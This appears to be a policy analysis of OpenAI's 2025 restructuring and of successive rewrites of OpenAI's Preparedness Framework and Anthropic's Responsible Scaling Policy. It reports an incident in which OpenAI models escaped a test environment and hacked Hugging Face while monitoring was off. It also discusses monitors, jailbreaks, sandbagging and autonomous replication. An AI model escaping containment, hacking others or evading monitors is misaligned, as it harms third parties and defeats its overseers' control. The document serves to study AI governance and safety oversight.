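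There is some evidence that the committee uses its powers. In May 2026 Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally requested a delay to a model twice, and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He reported no resistance from the company. His testimony counts against the harshest criticism of the new structure, made by Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen. In October 2025 Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence of it ever imposing its values on the business. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed which models the two formal delays involved, how long they lasted or how much they cost.

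The committee's resources are a weaker point. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the PBC. The committee could get that help under California's terms, which require the PBC to give the Foundation the staff, technology and services it reasonably needs, without charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. But Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the trial that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization", an odd description of a body whose committee can stop a release. He was answering a question about safety research, so he may not have meant to describe oversight as well.

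When the conversion closed, the Foundation had eight directors, and all except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. OpenAI said it wanted the mission and commercial success to advance together, and to avoid "fragmented governance". Two hostile boards could paralyse a company, but the Foundation's most important power is to dismiss PBC directors who neglect the mission, and its directors would mostly be dismissing themselves. Directors on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties, which helps only if the problem is confusion about those duties.

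The memorandum required a second Foundation-only director within a year. On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who also joined the committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he didn't think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the deal, called his appointment the bare minimum. That is true of the number of Foundation-only directors, since nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards, and Kolter and Christiano would need four of those nine to form a majority. But the choice of Christiano went beyond the minimum. California's wording referred to a "current" director, so OpenAI could have met the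 requirement by taking an existing director off the PBC's board. Instead, it appointed a new director with relevant expertise, as Not For Private Gain had asked.

### What the attorneys general can enforce, and for how long

Jennings and Bonta could already sue the nonprofit's directors for neglecting its charitable purpose. In principle they still can, if the Foundation keeps PBC directors who undermine the mission or the committee allows the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. But such a case would depend on the directors' judgment and motives, which are hard to prove. The written terms are easier to enforce because a court can check whether OpenAI published an annual report or appointed a second Foundation-only director by the deadline.

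Disputes under California's memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The parties are Attorney General Rob Bonta and the OpenAI Foundation, so when the memorandum obliges the PBC to do something, the state's most direct route is to enforce it against the Foundation. The memorandum doesn't set fines. Bonta agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI's information was accurate and complete, and he reserved all his rights, so California could still act if OpenAI misled it.

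The Foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of four things:

- a change of control of the PBC
- a change to the PBC's mission
- a charter amendment that ends the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors or materially reduces the rights of its Class N shares
- a move of either headquarters out of California

The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, and the notice period doesn't begin until the notice is complete. This gives the state time to go to court, but not the power to veto a change. The list of changes that require notice doesn't expressly include amending the rule that directors consider only the mission when deciding safety questions. Deleting that rule would need the Foundation's written approval and would contradict the memorandum, but OpenAI could argue that it didn't have to notify California first.

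The terms last for different periods:

| Term | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| Foundation's power to appoint and remove directors, and its approval rights | As long as it holds the Class N shares, which its board may choose to give up |
| Mission-only rule on safety | Until the PBC amends its certificate with the Foundation's approval |
| Committee's authority | No end date; California must get advance notice of material changes |
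| Free staff and services for the Foundation | Until the Foundation agrees in writing to end them |
| Second Foundation-only director | Due within a year, with no minimum period of service |
| Annual public reports and regular meetings with officials | No end date |
| California's memorandum as a whole | Until both parties agree in writing to end it |

The Foundation's board could therefore end its own control by giving up the Class N shares. That would presumably count as a change of control and require notice. A future attorney general could also agree with OpenAI to end the memorandum, so its protection depends on who holds that elected office and who sits on the board.

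### How the parties judged the result

OpenAI defends the conversion largely on financial grounds. Taylor argued that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives", whereas under the profit caps it might have waited indefinitely for profits that never came. The Foundation pledged $25 billion for work on health and disease and technical defences against AI risks. Taylor also called the arrangement the strongest "mission-focused governance in the industry", because the nonprofit still controlled the business and shared its mission.

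The officials claimed a narrower achievement. Jennings had set out to put the safety mission ahead of the PBC's financial interests, keep the nonprofit in control and get it fair treatment on money and access to OpenAI's technology. Bonta cited concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets, along with OpenAI's commitment to stay in California (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). The signed terms largely support the officials on control and safety. But their claim that the mission has priority throughout the enterprise is too broad, because directors can still balance it against profit in any decision that isn't about safety or security.

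Critics were divided over the conversion. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged the two attorneys general to reject an earlier version that gave the nonprofit a $100 billion stake, and the group still opposed the deal after the stake grew to $130 billion. It complained that OpenAI had been operating as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023, which a larger stake couldn't fix.

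The Not For Private Gain campaigners called the conversion contrary to OpenAI's mission but "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal. They welcomed the mission-only rule, the power to halt releases, the majority-independent board and the readoption of the Charter. They also thought oversight by the attorneys general might become more active in practice, since OpenAI now had to report and attend meetings. They regretted the loss of management control and of the nonprofit's claim on AGI, and they couldn't assess the financial terms without knowing the size of the warrant.

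Both halves of that verdict can be true because they use different baselines. The December 2024 plan never took effect, so the improvement on it shows how much the attorneys general achieved. Judging whether OpenAI's constraints weakened requires comparing the result with the 2019 structure. By that comparison, the change to the nonprofit's control comes closest to legalistic hollowing. The word "control" survived and each step followed the rules, but outside safety the Foundation lost the power to make business decisions itself. The case is much weaker on safety, where the old duty to put the mission first still applies and a contract and two attorneys general now back the committee's power.

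### What has changed since

The October terms gave the Charter new support after the capped-profit agreements ended, by requiring the PBC to publish it as the principles it "will use to execute the Mission". A lawyer in Jennings's office called this requirement one of the key concessions. But in a June 2026 policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) described its work as "guided by five core principles". These are Altman's principles from that April, and they omit the Charter's stop-and-assist promise. OpenAI hasn't explained which text it would follow if a careful rival came close to AGI.

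In July 2026, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY joined the boards of both the Foundation and the PBC. Both companies are OpenAI customers. Not For Private Gain counted six of the Foundation's ten directors at that point as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. A customer's chief executive may still be independent, but the PBC's board decides for itself which of its members are.

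In their review that September, the campaigners found or presumed OpenAI compliant with most of the terms, but marked three as potentially breached: the mission-only rule, the resources owed to the Foundation and the independence of the PBC's board. Their doubts about the mission-only rule came mainly from an incident in July, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked another company. A serious failure doesn't prove that directors put profit first, and the campaigners didn't know what the committee had been told. Musk's suit, which accused OpenAI of betraying its mission by becoming a for-profit business, failed (Arroyo, 2026, *OpenAI poaches another SpaceX sales lead for cybersecurity business*).

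New investment has made the Foundation richer but reduced its share of OpenAI. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. If all the money bought new shares, the Foundation's stake fell to about 22.3 per cent, worth some $190 billion. In November OpenAI raised another $15 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, which cited CNBC. On the same assumption, the stake would be about 22 per cent, worth around $275 billion. Dilution doesn't affect the Class N powers, but to remove a director, other shareholders would now need about 85 per cent of the shares that the Foundation doesn't own, down from 90.

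A stock market listing could bring further changes. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially filed for an initial public offering (IPO) but hadn't decided when to hold it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*. By November it was aiming for 2027, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reported.

None of California's terms expires when OpenAI lists, but companies often rewrite their certificates before going public. If OpenAI's new version materially reduced the Class N rights, the Foundation would have to approve it and California would get its 21 days' notice. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also serve the PBC, so the notice may be a more important check than the Foundation's approval. The committee's approval right rests on a separate contract, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that it will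 remain in force after the listing. Investors will probably want to know this too, and OpenAI would normally have to disclose its certificate and material contracts in the public version of the filing.

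## How has OpenAI's Preparedness Framework been rewritten?

The Safety and Security Committee can stop a release, but most of the standards for judging a model come from the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI published a beta version on 18 December 2023 and replaced it on 15 April 2025. In August 2026 it promised another rewrite.

### The December 2023 version

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four categories of catastrophic risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy, which included a model's ability to copy itself or do AI research unaided. It defined a catastrophe as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or many people killed or severely harmed.

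Each category had four levels: low, medium, high and critical. A model rated medium for persuasion could write text as convincing as a typical op-ed in a reputable newspaper, while one rated critical could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

OpenAI would score each model twice on the same tests, first without safeguards and then with them. Three rules depended on the scores:

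- If a model reached high in any category before safeguards, OpenAI had to harden its security against theft of the model.
- OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or lower after safeguards.
- OpenAI could develop a model further only if it scored high or lower after safeguards, although work to make the model safer could continue.

The limits on release and development amounted to a pause commitment, a promise not to train or release a model until the required safeguards are in place.

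A Preparedness team ran the tests and reported every month. OpenAI's leadership appointed the members of a Safety Advisory Group, which made recommendations. The chief executive or a delegate then decided, with or without the group's advice, and the board could reverse the decision. Amendments to the framework went through the same process, so nobody outside OpenAI had to agree to them.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, was glad the document existed but found it very vague in places and thought its critical thresholds were too high. He warned that it would work only if OpenAI honoured its spirit.

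### The changes of April 2025

By April 2025, OpenAI thought its models would soon be dangerous enough to need safeguards as well as tests. It was also releasing improved models more often. OpenAI presented the new version as more focused and more demanding in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

Critics disagreed with parts of that description. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from the newsletter AI Lab Watch, called the new version "clearly better but underspecified and totally inadequate", especially on misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected to the removal of persuasion. The table lists the main changes in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's reasons for them, and the objections to them. Objections not attributed to a named critic come from comparing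 the two versions.

| Change | Direction | OpenAI's reason | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion leaves the framework | Looser | It doesn't meet the new criteria | Mowshowitz: OpenAI remains responsible for the worst cases |
| Self-replication becomes a research topic | Looser | The threat model isn't mature enough | This ability used to count as critical |
| Nuclear and radiological risks become a research topic | Looser | Nobody can study them fully outside a classified setting | They no longer have a threshold that blocks release |
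| Cybersecurity thresholds cover more models | Tighter | Thresholds should match specific risks | Mowshowitz had already called the 2023 critical levels too high |
| A judgement about safeguards replaces the second score | Unclear | Repeating the capability tests was a flawed method | AI Lab Watch: no stated level of assurance |
| New safeguards against misaligned models | Tighter | Models increasingly act on their own | AI Lab Watch: much better, but still inadequate |
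| Tests of fine-tuned versions become conditional | Looser | Tests should match the access that attackers will have | A thief could fine-tune a stolen model |
| The fixed trigger for tests during training goes | Unclear | Models now improve without major training runs | OpenAI guarantees fewer tests before a model is finished |
| Outside audits become conditional | Looser | None in the change log | OpenAI decides when a model warrants them |
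| Yearly safety drills lose priority | Looser | Continuous simulated attacks on safeguards are more durable | Such attacks don't rehearse managers' decisions in an emergency |
| OpenAI promises to publish results and review the framework yearly | Tighter | The public must be able to trust its compliance | OpenAI may redact or summarise the results |

OpenAI also allowed itself to adjust its safeguards, on several conditions, if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without similar protection.

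### Which risks still count

Since April 2025 a risk has had to meet five criteria before OpenAI gives it a threshold:

1. **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a way for the capability to cause severe harm.
2. **Measurable:** tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. **Net new:** people couldn't cause the same harm, at the same scale and cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
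5. **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or couldn't feasibly repair it.

Three "Tracked Categories" met all five criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The second criterion is awkward for a safety policy because a risk can be serious before anyone knows how to test for it. OpenAI responded with five "Research Categories", for which it promises to develop threat models and tests: long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests), autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological capabilities.

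The 2025 version sets no thresholds for its research categories, which matters most for autonomous replication. Under the 2023 version, a model that could survive and copy itself in the wild, or steal its own weights (the learned numbers that make it work), counted as critical. OpenAI would have had to stop developing it until safeguards lowered the score. The 2025 version drops that rule and lists making replication a tracked category only as a "potential response".

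OpenAI also dropped the low and medium levels, explaining that they "were not operationally involved" in its preparedness work. That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 version, under which a model could be released only if it scored medium or lower after safeguards were applied. The levels became unnecessary only because OpenAI dropped this post-safeguard score at the same time.

The two remaining cybersecurity levels became easier to reach:

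| Level | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| High | Develops proofs of concept for valuable exploits against hardened targets unaided, or carries out such operations from a detailed plan | Removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets |
| Critical | Develops working exploits for unknown flaws "across all software projects", or devises and carries out novel attacks from a general goal | Develops such exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or devises and carries out novel attacks from a general goal |

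Probably no model could have broken into all software, so the old wording made half of the Critical definition nearly unusable. The changes in biology were mixed. OpenAI now measures the help a model gives to novices against the tools available in 2021, which stops the threshold from rising as other AI models improve. But helping an expert develop a new biological threat, which used to count as High, appears only under Critical in the 2025 version, and only if the threat is "highly dangerous".

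OpenAI raised the critical threshold for self-improvement in 2025. Under the 2023 framework, a model would have met it by conducting AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding and validating a way to double computing efficiency. Under the 2025 version, a model has to be a superhuman research scientist, or make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months.

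### Why persuasion left

OpenAI argued that many persuasion risks need "solutions at a systemic or societal level", such as laws on labelling the origin of AI content. It would handle its own part through the Model Spec (its public guide to how its models should behave), a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It cited its definition of severe harm but didn't show which of the five criteria persuasion failed.

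Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported the change under a headline that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI had claimed only that the risk belonged under other policies. Mowshowitz accepted this for moderate persuasion, but argued that no response by society could deal with a model able to talk almost anyone into acting against their interests, and that a preparedness framework exists to track dangers long before they arrive.

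His objection is strong because none of the three substitutes requires OpenAI to measure how persuasive a model is before release, or to hold it back if the result is alarming. Some of the old category survived, as the 2023 version included tests for deception and social engineering under persuasion, and the 2025 version mentions both in its research categories. OpenAI announced the removal and gave reasons for it, so this was an open repeal rather than legalistic hollowing.

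New laws led OpenAI to address manipulation again in May 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for complying with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice, lists "harmful manipulation", including election interference, among the risks it covers. But it sets no levels for manipulation, calls the approach "exploratory" and favours monitoring after release over tests beforehand. OpenAI can also revise the Model Spec separately, and on 29 October 2026 it reorganised that document around five values, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

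### From a score to a judgement

OpenAI had a good reason to abandon the second score. A model that has learned to refuse hacking requests will also refuse the hacking tests and score low, even if a determined attacker could get past its refusals. The 2023 version told testers to look for the "worst known case" but gave them no method for testing the safeguards themselves.

Under the 2025 version, staff write a Safeguards Report on any model that crosses a threshold. The report covers the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each, how well those safeguards work and how much risk is left. The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

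The evidence is better than before, but the standard it must meet is vaguer. The earlier framework described "Medium" for every category, however imperfectly, whereas the new one gives no number or description for "sufficiently minimize". OpenAI promises to set a target for each safeguard, but only case by case. For example, it suggests measuring how quickly it can fix a known jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's refusals), but doesn't commit to a speed. AI Lab Watch concluded that the framework therefore "isn't much of a commitment".

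The rule for Critical models is also hard to classify. OpenAI must halt development "until we have specified safeguards and security controls" that would meet a Critical standard. This is stricter than the 2023 rule in that a model can't avoid the halt by scoring well once safeguards are applied. But OpenAI writes the standard itself, and the 2025 version doesn't require it to publish the result or get outside approval for it.

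### Fewer guaranteed tests

In 2023 OpenAI promised to test versions of each model fine-tuned (trained further) for a particular kind of misuse, with no safeguards in place. Since 2025 it has promised to test a version that almost never refuses requests, using the strongest settings and the best available tools. It now gives fine-tuning only as an example of what it would do "if the weights will be released".

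Removing refusals makes a model willing to help with an attack, while fine-tuning might also make it better at the task. OpenAI's approach is reasonable for customers who can't retrain the model, though OpenAI has to reconsider its tests if it starts letting them do so. The approach is less reassuring about thieves, who could fine-tune a stolen model. In the change log, OpenAI describes this revision as "more detail" about testing and doesn't mention that it narrowed an earlier promise. Of the April 2025 changes, this one best fits the charge of quietly weakening a rule.

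The 2023 version required tests before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) more than doubled. OpenAI would therefore have had to test a model about three times as its effective compute grew tenfold. The 2025 version requires automated tests before each covered release, but requires tests at a checkpoint during development only if OpenAI forecasts a severe risk before release. A model in training may therefore face fewer tests than before. The 2025 version also extends testing to powerful agents that only OpenAI's staff use and to existing models whose features change significantly.

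The 2025 version also stopped assigning duties to the Preparedness team by name. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026, which OpenAI disputes (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Even if the report was right, disbanding the team wouldn't in itself have broken the framework.

### One model under both versions

Suppose OpenAI trains a model that can break into well-defended company networks when someone gives it a detailed plan. The model has High cyber capability under both versions of the framework. OpenAI teaches it to refuse such requests and adds a monitor that flags suspicious accounts. Outside experts then spend fifty hours finding a jailbreak that restores the model's full ability, and the monitor takes about a day to catch them.

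Under the 2023 version, OpenAI must first secure the model against theft. Its staff can then use the model widely, because the release rule covers only uses with an external impact. Before releasing the model, OpenAI repeats the cyber tests in the worst known case, which now includes the jailbreak. The model still scores high, so OpenAI can't offer it to the public until it fixes the jailbreak or otherwise lowers the score to medium. OpenAI could limit access to trusted customers, which the 2023 version lists as a possible safeguard.

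Under the 2025 version, OpenAI again has to secure the model, and it must have safeguards against misalignment before its own staff use it at large scale. For the public release, the Safeguards Report would include the fifty hours of effort and the day's delay. The Safety Advisory Group could find that few criminals would put in that much effort, and that the monitor would stop them before they caused hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's leadership could then approve the release even though the jailbreak still worked.

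The 2025 version is stricter about internal use and gives OpenAI more freedom over public release. But the strictness of the 2023 version depended on the quality of the testing. If the experts never found the jailbreak, the model would refuse the test requests, score low and go on sale. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI would still need evidence that its refusals and monitoring worked.

The difference is larger for a model that reaches High only after fine-tuning on examples of hacking. OpenAI would have treated such a model as high under the 2023 version. Under the 2025 version, it might never test the model with that fine-tuning if it planned to keep the weights private, and without that test none of the High safeguards would apply.

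The 2023 release rule probably never stopped a model. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that even its most advanced models weren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks without safeguards. By June, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it was preparing for models that approached the High threshold in biology. It had therefore replaced the rule about two months before the rule was likely to matter. That timing fits a company that discovered a flaw while preparing to apply its rule, but also one that wanted more room before the rule took effect.

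### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework again. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI cited its models' July hack of the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence that its upcoming model Astra had Critical cyber capability. It wanted a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

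According to a press report, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI said that the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. That date is correct for the basic design and the way OpenAI makes decisions, but the tracked categories, the judgement about safeguards and the wording of the cyber thresholds all dated from April 2025.

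The clearest gap was in the rules for models that OpenAI was still training or testing. For a model with High cyber capability, the 2025 version required security controls during development, but required safeguards against misalignment only for large-scale internal deployment. It arguably didn't require those safeguards for an experimental model in a test environment. OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring hadn't covered all training and use of models with tools, and Constantin reports that the monitoring wasn't running on the model that escaped.

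OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework to combine monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment, and to better reflect the capabilities of future models. It also intended to involve outside organisations. It gave no date and published no draft clauses.

OpenAI wrote in the 2025 version that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it did not do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) classified Astra as Critical under the existing thresholds and concluded that the company's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". OpenAI released the model two days later. It had not promised the update, but the omission mattered because the 2025 version describes detailed safeguards only for High models, so readers had to rely on blog posts for Critical ones.

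OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the framework by 1 December 2026. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reported that Altman and Brockman proposed, around that date, shared limits on how far AI should surpass human abilities. Developers would show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. The proposal was for the whole industry and didn't amend OpenAI's framework.

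### Practices outside the framework

OpenAI did announce stricter practices during these months. One was the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, posted on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), posted on 18 November, described safety cases as a process the company had introduced.

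| Subject | Framework text of April 2025 | Practice announced in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing to train a model | Safeguards sufficient for the risk once a model is Critical | Stronger evidence of alignment throughout training |
| Monitoring | One of several possible safeguards | Compulsory for reinforcement learning and tests with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Internet access | Restricting it is a possible safeguard | No live internet access during frontier training |
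| Safety reviews | Before covered releases, including some internal ones | Before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before external release |
| Outside evaluators | When OpenAI thinks a release warrants them and they are available | Signed agreements with four organisations |

The four evaluators are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. They get access to some of the internal resources OpenAI's researchers use, so they can do more than check a finished model's scores. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* also describes a "Control Room" that can stop further output from a research workload within 35 seconds of an order.

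These practices are stricter than the framework, and some require substantial resources. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run it. A comparison of only the 2023 and 2025 versions of the framework would not show this tightening.

But a blog post is easier to abandon than a framework. OpenAI described its guidelines for safety cases as initial and expected them to change. It could reconnect its training systems to the internet without amending the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI has promised to publish a changelog with its reasons within 30 days of any material update to the Frontier Governance Framework, but the Preparedness Framework has no equivalent deadline.

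## How has Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy been rewritten?

Anthropic has revised its framework far more often than OpenAI has revised its own. The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) has gone through at least nine versions, five of which took effect between February and July 2026. The company logs the changes in the policy itself, most recently in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

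| Version | In effect from | Main changes | Effect on Anthropic's freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version | |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | An argued case replaces fixed tests; self-replication becomes a checkpoint | Mostly greater |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Adds and splits thresholds; drops the promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Leaves more insiders out of the ASL-3 security standard | Greater |
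| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Drops the pause commitment; adds Risk Reports and a Roadmap | Greater over training and release, smaller over disclosure |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Redefines the AI research threshold | Mixed |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets Anthropic's trust demand outside review | Smaller |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons | Mixed |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Raises the AI research threshold; lets fewer staff see unredacted reports; requires Anthropic to disclose redactions | Mostly greater |

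Version 3.4 appears to be the latest. In November 2026 Anthropic was considering another update, to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

### How the pause was supposed to work

Anthropic built the early versions around if-then promises. If a model reached a threshold, Anthropic would have certain safeguards in place before going further. It grouped these safeguards into graded sets called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 applied to every model at first and was strong enough to stop most opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse, as well as theft by criminal gangs, terrorists and corporate spies. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed in version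 1.0 to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

The procedure is easiest to follow in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025). Suppose tests can't rule out that a new model would help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical weapon, and criminals could plausibly steal the model. Anthropic would have had to:

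1. treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold, because doubt counted as a crossing
2. find a quick substitute for the missing protection, such as moving the model's weights to an isolated network
3. delete the weights if no substitute was good enough
4. pause the training of any other model that became equally capable, until the ASL-3 security standard was in place

Anthropic expected the harsher steps to be rare. The pause in training also depended only on protecting the model's weights from theft, so once they were secure, Anthropic could continue training even if it hadn't worked out how to stop customers from misusing the model.

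The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, decided whether the safeguards were good enough. The board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect some of its directors, but it didn't need the trust's agreement. About once a year, an outside reviewer would check whether Anthropic had followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound.

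### Fixed tests give way to an argued case

Under version 1.0 the board approved the tests in advance, and the tests had to include a margin so that Anthropic would get a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the danger. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced these rules with a requirement to make an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough below each threshold. It argued that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

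The new rule was stricter in one important way. Under the old rule, a model could be cleared by passing a bad test. Now Anthropic had to show that its tests were good, and failing to do so counted as crossing the threshold. But outsiders can check a pass mark more easily than an argument, as with the second score that OpenAI dropped in 2025.

Under version 1.0, a model that could survive and copy itself without help automatically triggered ASL-3. Version 2.0 also replaced this trigger with a checkpoint. Once a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, Anthropic would test it further and "aim to have met (or be close to meeting)" the ASL-3 security standard. Anthropic explained that it had chosen the original trigger while still working out what the threats were, and that it no longer thought those abilities, at that level, called for ASL-3. OpenAI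 removed its own replication threshold six months later.

Some of these changes came from experience. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it fell short of version 1.0. It finished one round of tests three days late. It replaced the tasks in its autonomy test without updating the policy, which arguably broke the rules. Some of its tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and in one field it hadn't designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin.

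Anthropic was candid in publishing that list, and it promised to track its compliance better. But it also relaxed two of the rules it had missed. After the three-day delay, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six, and after failing to establish the margin, it stopped specifying a number for it. The second change is easier to defend, because nobody could measure the margin with any confidence. For the longer interval, Anthropic argued that quarterly deadlines had forced its teams to test often instead of testing well. That may be right, but a three-day delay is weak evidence that the teams needed another three months.

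### The smaller changes of 2025

In version 2.1, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme. It also dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It argued that thresholds don't fall naturally into levels, and promised instead to review the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

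The old promise had required Anthropic to plan for a danger before it had a dangerous model to sell. This mattered in version 2.1 because Anthropic expected the new state-programme threshold to require ASL-4 safeguards but hadn't yet defined them. It still had to describe them before training or deploying a model that reached the threshold, but that is a much later deadline. Anthropic acknowledged in the policy's changelog that it had dropped the old promise, but the shorter entry on its website mentions only the new one.

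In May 2025, version 2.2 narrowed the ASL-3 security standard by changing a footnote. In March, the standard had covered theft by all employees except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning staff whom a foreign government had recruited or coerced. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, so the standard no longer covered a skilled engineer who planned to sell the model weights for personal gain.

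Anthropic had a reason for this too. The ASL-3 weapons threshold is about large numbers of people having an unguarded model, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak that worked on every question than through theft. It also thought the few employees who could steal the weights added little risk. That is reasonable if a thief keeps the weights, but a thief who posts them online would give everyone an unguarded model.

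Version 2.2 narrowed the ASL-3 standard to cover fewer threats, but kept its name, in the same month that Anthropic first activated ASL-3. It added nothing in return. Anthropic called the revision minor, and the footnote is short. If Anthropic's controls on its own staff would not have met the earlier standard, this is a small case of legalistic hollowing.

### Version 3.0 drops the pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. That commitment ended on 24 February 2026, after 29 months. Anthropic (2026) presented the change as the result of more than two years' experience, and promised to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent.

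Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if it paused while less careful developers carried on, the world might be less safe. The table shows where the stronger protections went. SL4 is the fourth of five levels on a scale for protecting model weights that the research organisation RAND devised.

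| Danger | Version 2.1 | Anthropic's own plan in 3.0 | Recommendation for the industry in 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model helps people with basic training make biological or chemical weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more dangerous |
| A model helps expert teams make new kinds of weapon | ASL-4 safeguards expected | Apply ASL-3 protections to more uses; advise policymakers | The same argument for well-resourced teams, probably with security near SL4 |
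| AI dramatically speeds up AI research | At least ASL-4 security | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, alignment tests and Risk Reports | Security near SL4, and controls on every insider |

Some of the recommendations are stricter than anything in version 2.1. For example, the controls on insiders should hold against a company's chief executive. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its own standard covered. It now recommended protection against all of them, but did not promise to provide it.

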